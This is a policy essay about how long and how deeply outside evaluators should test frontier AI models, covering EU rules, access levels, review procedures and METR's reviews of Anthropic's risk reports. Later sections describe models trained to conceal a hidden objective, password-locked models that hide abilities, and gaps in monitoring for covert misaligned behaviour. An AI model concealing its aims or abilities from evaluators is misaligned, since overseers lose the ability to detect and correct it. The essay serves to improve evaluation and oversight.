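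That margin strongly affects whether a model qualifies for the exemption. Suppose a developer compares two equally capable models on ten independent benchmarks, and chance makes the new one score higher on each benchmark half the time. With no margin, the new model would pass all ten comparisons less than 0.1 per cent of the time. With a margin of two standard errors, it would pass all ten 79 per cent of the time, but a model that is really better by one standard error on every benchmark would also pass 18 per cent of the time. The Code tells developers to allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", which should make the exemption harder to claim.

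Quick benchmarks can also miss an improvement in one skill, as Anthropic's general index may have done with Mythos 5.1. The developer runs the comparison, so if it fails to elicit the new model's full capabilities, the model could be exempted from the outside test that might have exposed the mistake.

The second exemption applies when a developer looks for qualified evaluators and cannot appoint any. The developer must have started the search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must take the missing evidence into account when judging whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could make the search fail by offering bad terms. FAR.AI has turned down contracts that restricted its rights, and a call that gave the developer a veto over publication might attract nobody suitable. A regulator should therefore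 ask to see the terms before accepting that no one was available.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on these models through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August, the office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit that small cannot repeat many four-week tests, so it will have to rely heavily on what developers and their evaluators report.

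METR had ten working days with Mythos 5.1 and Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, both after these powers began. Neither figure shows a breach, because other evaluators may have had longer and the 20 days are only an example. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so European rules may not have covered that release, though they would presumably cover the public version, Fable 5.1.

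If the European Commission tests a model itself, it can demand much more than evaluators usually get. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to ask for the model's weights, the systems that run the model and every kind of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off logging that would record the tests. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

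The regulation sets no minimum length for these evaluations. Writing for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) had asked for evaluation periods that matched the model's complexity and risk, and for a right to extend them. The adopted articles on access include neither. These omissions matter less for the Commission than for an outside group with a contract, because the Commission decides when its own evaluation ends. But an evaluation that begins after release cannot inform the decision to release.

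Uuk also argued that the draft's independence test for the Commission's own experts was too narrow. The test covered ownership, management, resources and contracts over the previous 12 months, but not clearly research funding, advisory roles or arrangements for computing access. Such arrangements would include the free tokens that METR receives from developers. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. The final regulation kept the 12-month period as a minimum and added a declaration of interests, which Uuk had said was missing.

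According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), separate requirements will apply to evaluators hired by developers. The AI Office presented a proposal to 19 expert organisations in July 2026 and published its response in October. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* states that the office intends to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and that participants suggested clearer criteria for financial and management independence. For evaluators that charge a developer for tests, a score could distinguish a small fee from a large share of income. The office says its views may change, so evaluators cannot yet be sure that their current funding will be acceptable.

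### AEF-1 and two sets of levels

Evaluators have also written their own standard, AEF-1. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testing organisations, and was announced on the event page for the network's launch (Transluce, *AI Evaluator Forum*). AEF-1 sets "minimum operating conditions". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of them: "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The standard also recommends that evaluators see the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), existing internal test results and relevant information about training, and that they be able to fine-tune the model if users will be able to.

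SecureBio's rules on payment, control of its methods and the reporting of limited access build on AEF-1, and they illustrate how an evaluator might apply the standard to conflicts of interest, autonomy and disclosure. The condition of sufficient access can suit any kind of test, but it does not settle whether five days are enough, and a developer in a hurry will interpret "sufficient" differently from an evaluator.

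Charnock and colleagues tried to make such words more definite by describing three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, with checkpoints, a version that does not refuse, and the chain of thought | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
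| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data, and the probability the model gives each token | Detailed internal testing methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Full access to internal workings | Full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

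Charnock and colleagues present AL1, which includes 20 business days of testing, as the least the Code of Practice allows, but none of the documented testing periods clearly provides that much time. They also describe AL1 inconsistently, since they say it gives evaluators too little time to rerun tests or design new ones, but their table gives it the same minimum time as AL2.

If a developer releases a model because tests found no dangerous capability, the release depends on the results, so under the criterion for AL3 the evaluators should have the deepest access. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried such access on a closed model by January 2026. AL3 would be excessive for a model far below the danger threshold. For a model close to the threshold, the proposal implies that the developer should either provide AL3 access or stop relying on the claim that the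 model lacks dangerous capabilities.

Deeper access can save some time. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer one time in a thousand, evaluators who can only ask questions need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If they can see the token probabilities, they can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly. But Charnock and colleagues warn that time and access are poor substitutes for each other, because evaluators usually need longer to use deeper access.

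The access levels do not measure independence, but the four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* come closer, because they rank audits partly by how much the auditor must rely on the company's word. The first level matches the best current practice and would be the baseline for advanced AI in general. The second, a near-term goal for the leading companies, gives the auditor more non-public information and covers more of the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

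*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors. It also recommends that each audit finding state the conditions under which it is valid and expire when they no longer hold. A claim that a model cannot do something needs such conditions because a new harness can make last month's result obsolete. The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organizations that might gain work if auditing became standard. The recommendations still deserve consideration, but developers should have a say in how much auditing is enough.

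### What American law asks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part.

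SB 53 does not require outside testing, so a developer could comply by truthfully reporting that there was none. The law also sets no minimum number of days or staff for testing. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer could break the law by claiming that its model lacked a dangerous capability when it knew the claim was wrong. A developer that sincerely believed the result of a hurried test would probably not violate this rule. Disclosure may still shame a company into better testing, but only if its report includes details such as how long evaluators had access. The law requires developers to report "the extent" of evaluators' involvement, which could mean much less detail than that.

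Two proposals in Congress would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Neither is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

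At present, a developer that hands over a model late leaves its evaluators with less time. Under the MONITOR Act, a late hand-over would instead delay the developer's own release, provided that it needed approval and the regulator insisted on full testing. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators could follow a model through training, so they would not have to keep a separate access period from being cut short. Because they would work beside the same people every day, they would need protection from the groupthink that can affect in-house teams. They would also need enough specialists to cover every danger, and a government may find these hard to recruit.

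### Objections to a fixed minimum

Developers object to longer testing because it delays releases. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, treats third-party assessment as a complement to internal work, for use "where appropriate". Charnock and colleagues accept that longer windows take up developers' staff time and can disrupt release schedules. A delay can also deprive the public of benefits, such as a model's help in defending their networks.

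Outside testing often delays a release by less than the length of the test, because developers have other work to finish first. If a company needs 12 working days after it has a release candidate to complete its safeguards and its own tests, a 20-day outside test run at the same time adds eight days. A common rule would also reduce the pressure from competitors, since they would have to wait too. This works only for competitors that the rule covers, and a developer could still release a model first in countries without such a rule.

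A model may also change during the window, so that evaluators spend 20 days on a version nobody will use. Charnock and colleagues raise this problem without solving it. A standard could split the time, with perhaps 15 days for early checkpoints and the last five for the release candidate. Evaluators would keep most of what they had learned, since a harness they had fixed to stop cutting off instructions would still work on a new checkpoint. If the score rose suddenly in the last five days, they should be able to ask for more time.

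Only some changes made after testing call for new capability tests. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is about the model without its safeguards, so a better filter on the finished product has little effect on that claim. Further training or new tools could raise the model's test scores, so a standard should require the developer to tell its evaluators about these changes. Otherwise, a developer could meet a minimum testing time by giving evaluators 20 days with a checkpoint much weaker than the model it releases.

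The shortage of evaluators is a more serious objection. Suppose five developers each release five major models a year, and each model needs an outside test for each of the four risks that the Code of Practice specifies: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attack and harmful manipulation. That makes 100 tests. A team that works 240 days a year could complete 48 five-day tests but only 12 twenty-day ones, so the longer tests would need at least nine teams instead of three. Even nine could be hard to find, because few groups can test a model for chemical weapons at all.

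Recent releases have also been close together. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. An evaluator that wanted 20 business days with each model before release would have had to start on Opus 5.5 a week before finishing with Mythos 5.1, so a small organisation might have had to choose between them.

Strict independence rules would make the shortage worse, because many of the people who know how to elicit a model's capabilities learned to do it at an AI company. Uuk suggests a transition period until August 2028, during which people could move straight from a developer to evaluating for the Commission. After that, a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous 12 months would exclude them. Evaluators could have no ties to developers during their appointment, and would have to wait 12 months after it ends before forming any. This seems a sensible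 compromise for a young field, although someone who has just left a company should not test that company's models.

The last common objection is that a minimum encourages box-ticking. A team can have a model for 20 days and run all its tests in the first three, and the developer could still report a 20-day access window. Gujarat's old audit rules did not stop auditors from misreporting pollution. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges the danger and proposes a body to oversee auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation.

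The international guidance in NAAIMES sets no minimum for days, staff or independence, but as another safeguard it recommends that evaluators plan and approve their experiments before they receive the model and keep a record of every setting they tried and discarded. A reviewer would then notice if, for example, a team's log had no entries after the third day. NAAIMES does not settle whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice, which small evaluators will need to know to meet a common standard.

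A minimum is still useful because the shortest tests now last only three working days, far less than a reasonable standard would require. For most models, a standard could require evaluators to test for 20 working days or until results plateaued, whichever came first. The evaluators would decide when results had plateaued, so they could finish early on a minor update. If a model's results were still improving after 20 days, the developer would have to extend the test or accept that the evidence didn't show the model lacked the capability.

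### Periodic assessment of a whole company

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assessed the risk from AI agents inside four companies over February and March. The assessment's timing did not depend on release dates, unlike tests of a single model just before its launch.

No launch depended on METR's assessment, so the companies had less reason to rush it. An evaluator that stays in contact with a company can also keep its harness connected, which would save most of the two days that connecting the model took in the earlier worked example. It can also learn the oddities of each new model as it appears.

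Periodic assessment also covers models that a company uses internally and may never release. A test before release comes too late to prevent harm if these models escape control during development or staff misuse them. A longer relationship with the company gives an evaluator a better chance of getting the deep access that METR thinks it would need to tell whether a model has learned to hide its misbehaviour.

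But a periodic report cannot support an inability claim about a model that did not exist when the evaluators did their work. Between July and the end of September 2026, Anthropic released Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. An annual or half-yearly report would have missed at least one of them before launch. Evaluators could predict a new model's abilities from the trend in earlier ones, but a prediction is least reliable when a model is much better than expected, which is also when the public most needs a test.

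The terms of METR's pilot would also make a weak minimum standard, because they let a company withdraw silently. Under such a standard, the companies with the worst results would be the most likely to drop out of the report. A mandatory version would have to name every participant in advance and bar them from withdrawing because of the findings.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes combining the two approaches, with regular reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, and extra reviews after a major release or accident. For dangerous capabilities, evaluators with continuing access could run a prepared set of tests on every release candidate and compare the results with their forecast. If the model scored well above the forecast, or came close to a danger threshold, the developer would have to allow a full 20-day test before release. An outside team would therefore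 decide which models needed the longer test, a decision that the Code of Practice's first exemption leaves largely to the developer.

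## Reviewing whether the effort was adequate

A minimum standard can give evaluators 20 days with a model, but someone still has to judge what they did with the time. The reviewer might work for a regulator, a customer, the developer's board or another evaluator, and has to decide whether the people likely to use or steal the model could get much more out of it than the evaluators did. With good records, the reviewer can do most of this work without running new tests.

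### The review procedure

A reviewer can take the questions in this order:

1. Who tested the model, and with what skills? The team needs both domain experts and engineers. If only engineers graded a virology test, a virologist should regrade a sample of the answers.
2. How many person-days did they spend? Three people with ten working days of access have 30 person-days, but only 18 remain for testing if set-up and writing take the whole team four days. Time spent attacking the safeguards doesn't count.
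3. Which version did they test? The reviewer needs the exact version and a list of the safeguards that were active. If it was an early checkpoint, the developer should rerun a sample of the tasks on the release version.
4. What did they try to fix? The evaluators should have a dated log of every change to the harness, instructions or model, including changes that failed.
5. Was the score still rising when they stopped? The log should give the score after each change, since a final score alone cannot answer this.
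6. Who could have suppressed a finding? The reviewer should read the contract and ask the developer for the names of all the evaluators it engaged, including any who published nothing.
7. What do the evaluators say they could not do? They may have had no fine-tuning access, too few tokens or no time for a whole subject. If an evaluator declined to reach a verdict, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6, the reviewer should treat that test as missing.

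This order can save work. If the evaluators tested a version that refused most of the tasks and counted the refusals as failures, the reviewer can stop there and ask for a new test.

The log takes longest to check. In its 2024 elicitation guidelines, METR describes how a third party can check it using the records of the final test. Every run that the evaluators counted as a failure should have a summary of what happened and why. The evaluators should also have a good reason for leaving the failure unfixed, such as that they tried to fix it on the practice tasks without success or that it never appeared there. Runs that they discarded or repeated need the same attention. If discarding or repeating runs significantly lowered the score, METR regards that as evidence that someone has gamed the evaluation.

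A reviewer who can't read every failed run can read a random sample. If a sample of 30 contains no easily fixed failures, the reviewer can be 95 per cent confident that such failures make up less than about 10 per cent of all failed runs. Even 10 per cent may be too many if the model scored close to the danger threshold.

The reviewer should judge the conclusion separately from the evidence for it, because a model may lack a capability even if the developer tested for it badly. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it assessed the adequacy of the information and the rigour of the analysis under separate headings. It thought that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have improved the report in places.

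### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

Most readers of a system card will never see a log or a contract. STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, sets out what developers should tell them. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard comes with a three-page template, and outsiders can also use the standard to grade a published report.

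Three of its items deal directly with elicitation. Developers should identify exactly which model versions they tested, list the safeguards active during testing and anything they did to adapt to those safeguards, and describe their elicitation techniques in enough detail for a reader to understand the test. The item on safeguards matters because some developers have published results only for models with safeguards in place.

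Other items help a reader judge how far to trust a low score. Developers should report the number of runs, the uncertainty in the score and the results under alternative test conditions. If a model scored 20 per cent with one harness and 35 per cent with another, a better harness might raise the score further. Under STREAM, developers should also report how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they had any notable disagreements about them.

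Developers should state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered these conditions in advance. Without advance registration, a company could see its model score 45 per cent on a test and then set the danger threshold at 50.

Readers also need to know about changes to familiar tests. For o3, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice format of a benchmark on laboratory protocols with open-ended questions, to make it harder and more realistic. This probably improved the test, but anyone who compared o3's score with older results on the original version could have blamed the model for a low score caused by the harder format.

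Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to leave them out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body.

STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a developer could follow it carefully after a hurried test. Its summary checklist has no item for person-days, the skills of the people doing the elicitation, or an evaluator's right to publish, so a reviewer would have to ask for these separately. The standard also concentrates on benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift trials. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend it to cyber attack.

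### Stronger checks

Even a team whose records show hard work can miss a capability. Four further checks test the team's judgement more directly.

The easiest way to review whether the effort was adequate is to ask evaluators for a signed statement. METR's guidelines, for example, ask them to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough to cover what the model could do with more elicitation, scale or time. Signing gives evaluators a reason to be careful, since a later team could embarrass them by proving them wrong. But a team that has tried very little will know of very few improvements, so it could sign honestly. The statement would be more useful with numbers, such as "we know of no change likely to add more than five points within two weeks".

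METR also suggests asking another team to try to beat the first team's score. The second team should start without the first team's harness, to avoid inheriting its mistakes, and try the harness later. If the second team does much better, the first score was too low. If it does no better, the reviewer can still learn from how much the two teams' fixes overlap, by applying a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations.

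Suppose that one team fixed ten faults in the test and the other fixed eight, with six in common. The second team found six of the first team's ten, so it probably finds about 60 per cent of all faults. If its eight faults are about 60 per cent of the total, there are about 13, of which the two teams have found 12. If they had only two faults in common, the estimated total would be 40, with 24 still to find. Both estimates are probably too low, because two teams are likely to notice the same obvious faults and miss the same obscure ones.

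Evaluators can also compare their predictions with what people achieve after release. This comes too late for that model, but the record helps them estimate g, the further gain that the most capable likely user would get, for later models. If the best public results on an evaluator's last three models were 5, 9 and 14 points above its own, a margin of 12 points on the next model would seem too small. The comparison works best on harmless tasks, such as ordinary programming, because people who use a model to plan an attack don't publish their scores, and safeguards limit what honest users can achieve on dangerous tasks.

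The fourth check is to plant something in a model and see whether the evaluators find it. Anthropic did this in 2025, as Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it predicted would score well with reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training, and to conceal this aim. For example, the model had learned that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate even where it did not belong.

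Researchers planted a hidden objective in a model and gave four teams three days to investigate it. None of the teams knew what the objective was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth team, which had only API access and no training data, did not.

This tested alignment auditing, in which people try to find out what goals a model has. It did not test whether the teams could draw out a hidden ability, so it gives no estimate of how often capability evaluators miss one. The API team's failure is still a warning for outside evaluators, most of whom work through an API, but one team's result may depend heavily on luck or skill.

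For capabilities, a reviewer could give the evaluators a mixture of ordinary models and password-locked models like those in *The Elicitation Game*, without telling them which were which. A team that found the hidden ability in five locked models out of five might still miss up to 45 per cent of such abilities, at 95 per cent confidence. It would need 29 successes in a row to bring that figure down to 10 per cent. Even then, an ability hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one that nobody has thought to look for.

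### An invented case

Suppose a company tests a model on 200 hacking tasks, and experts have set the danger threshold at solving 50 per cent of them. The in-house team gets the model to solve 31 per cent. An outside team of three then works on the model for another week and gets it to 38 per cent. The company announces that two teams have found the model well below the threshold.

The score rose by seven points in a week. Two more weeks at that rate would take it to 52 per cent, and criminals will have much longer than that. The model may be harmless, but the company has not shown that g is smaller than the remaining 12 points, so its inability claim fails as it stands.

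A straight line is a crude forecast because evaluators usually find the easy improvements first. Suppose instead that each week's gain is a fraction r of the previous week's. Future gains then total 7r/(1 − r) points, which stays below 12 only if r is less than 12/19, or about 0.63. The next week would therefore have to add less than about 4.4 points, and later gains would have to keep shrinking at least as fast. If the outside team gained only two points in another week, the formula would put the eventual score at about 41 per cent. But two weekly gains are not much of a trend, and the first compares different teams, so the reviewer would want other evidence too.

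| Evidence | Would help to rescue the claim | Would leave it unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Outside team's daily scores | 38% by Tuesday, then no gain from four serious changes | A gain of one or two points every day, including Friday |
| The 124 failed runs | 12 had an easily fixed cause, so the corrected score is 44% | 30 had an easily fixed cause, so the corrected score is 53% |
| Another outside team with its own harness | 40% | 47% and still rising |
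| Fine-tuning, if likely users could do it | 41%, with no gain from more training | 55% |

The daily scores could change how the reviewer interprets the seven-point rise. If the outside team reached 38 per cent almost at once, perhaps because it brought a better harness, then the rise was a single step rather than a steady climb, and the forecast of 52 per cent would have no basis. The company would still have to explain why its own team missed the improvement.

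The failed runs are probably the easiest evidence to obtain, because the records already exist. Counting every easily fixed failure as a success gives a corrected score of 44 per cent, which is below the threshold. With 200 tasks, the standard error is 3.5 points, and the one-sided 95 per cent upper limit on the model's true rate is 49.8 per cent. With only 100 tasks, the limit would be about 52 per cent, and the same corrected score would not be enough to show that the true rate is below the threshold.

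None of these results would be enough on its own to support the claim. A low corrected score does not account for improvements that nobody has thought of, and a team's score may level off because the team ran out of ideas. The claim would be reasonably well supported if the outside team's score had levelled off early in the week, the corrected score were 44 per cent, and a second outside team had reached only 40 per cent with different methods. If people could steal or download the weights, the company would also need the fine-tuning result.

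The reviewer would also check whether the company had the right to block the outside team's report. If it did, and it had hired two other teams that published nothing, the company should release those teams' scores before anyone relies on the 38 per cent figure.

### Wording a lower bound

If the company cannot produce this evidence, it can still publish the result, provided that it describes 38 per cent as the highest score anyone has reached so far. A suitable statement would be:

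> Three evaluators spent 15 person-days on the model and got it to score 38 per cent on 200 tasks (95 per cent confidence interval: 31 to 45 per cent). The score was still rising when access ended, and they did not fine-tune the model. This result is a lower bound on the model's capability and does not show that the model is below the 50 per cent danger threshold.

The confidence interval covers only chance variation in the score, not what a better harness might add. Many readers will mistake its upper end for the most the model can do unless the statement warns them.

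Some common phrases are misleading even when the numbers beside them are right. "The model cannot carry out these attacks" claims more than a failed attempt can show. "We found no evidence of dangerous capability" would be true even if the team had barely looked. "The model scored below the threshold" is accurate, but may lead readers to conclude that the model itself is below the threshold. People also copy scores into tables and news stories without the surrounding text, so the table in a system card should give the score as "at least 38%".

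### METR's October 2026 review

Outside reviewers have begun to examine developers' safety arguments in public. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers the risk of catastrophe from the company's models. It divides its argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful aims of its own, into eight claims. One, a sort of inability claim, is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", presumably the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Others concern the models' aims, and whether Anthropic's monitoring and other controls would limit the harm.

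Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed this part of the report in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, which included material the public could not see, and ran no tests for the review. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. During the company's check, METR made minor changes in response to comments but did not change any of its conclusions.

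METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and its models posed low risk as of July. But it based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

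These judgements are compatible. The silence of a smoke alarm that may not work is poor evidence that there is no fire, but someone might still believe there is none because the house contains little that could burn. METR's reason for reassurance will also weaken as models improve. Anthropic's list of limitations of its argument includes that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

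A reader of the public version would have thought the monitoring was better than it was, and METR could correct this only because it had the withheld examples. But METR could not check anything that Anthropic had also left out of the internal version.

Reviewers can discover more if they can ask questions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR sent Anthropic written follow-up questions and interviewed employees. In one case, METR's questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunication about whether its training methods might make the models' written reasoning harder to monitor.

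Developers may revise an argument after such questions, and readers should be able to find out what was wrong with the earlier version. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research, then published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

METR had much wider access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It drew on a private version of the August report and extensive other internal data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time for the models that existed on 15 July. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A company that reported only the agreement about catastrophe would hide the doubt about the threshold, which matters more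 to an inability claim.

Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. There may be good reasons to update a threshold, but a reviewer should also apply the old one to find out whether a model passes only because of the change.

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. It also lists SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and says evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate.

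Such access helps the public much less. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on questions where its own staff were unsure.

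Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can base safety standards on opaque judgement. She worries that it is too early to talk of "auditing" and "verifying", because companies do not make structured claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. An inability claim with fixed tasks and a published threshold is easier to check, but the estimate of g still depends on judgement. Developers could make this judgement less opaque by publishing the person-days spent, the score after each round of changes and the number of failures of each type. These figures would not help anyone build a weapon and would reveal little to a competitor.
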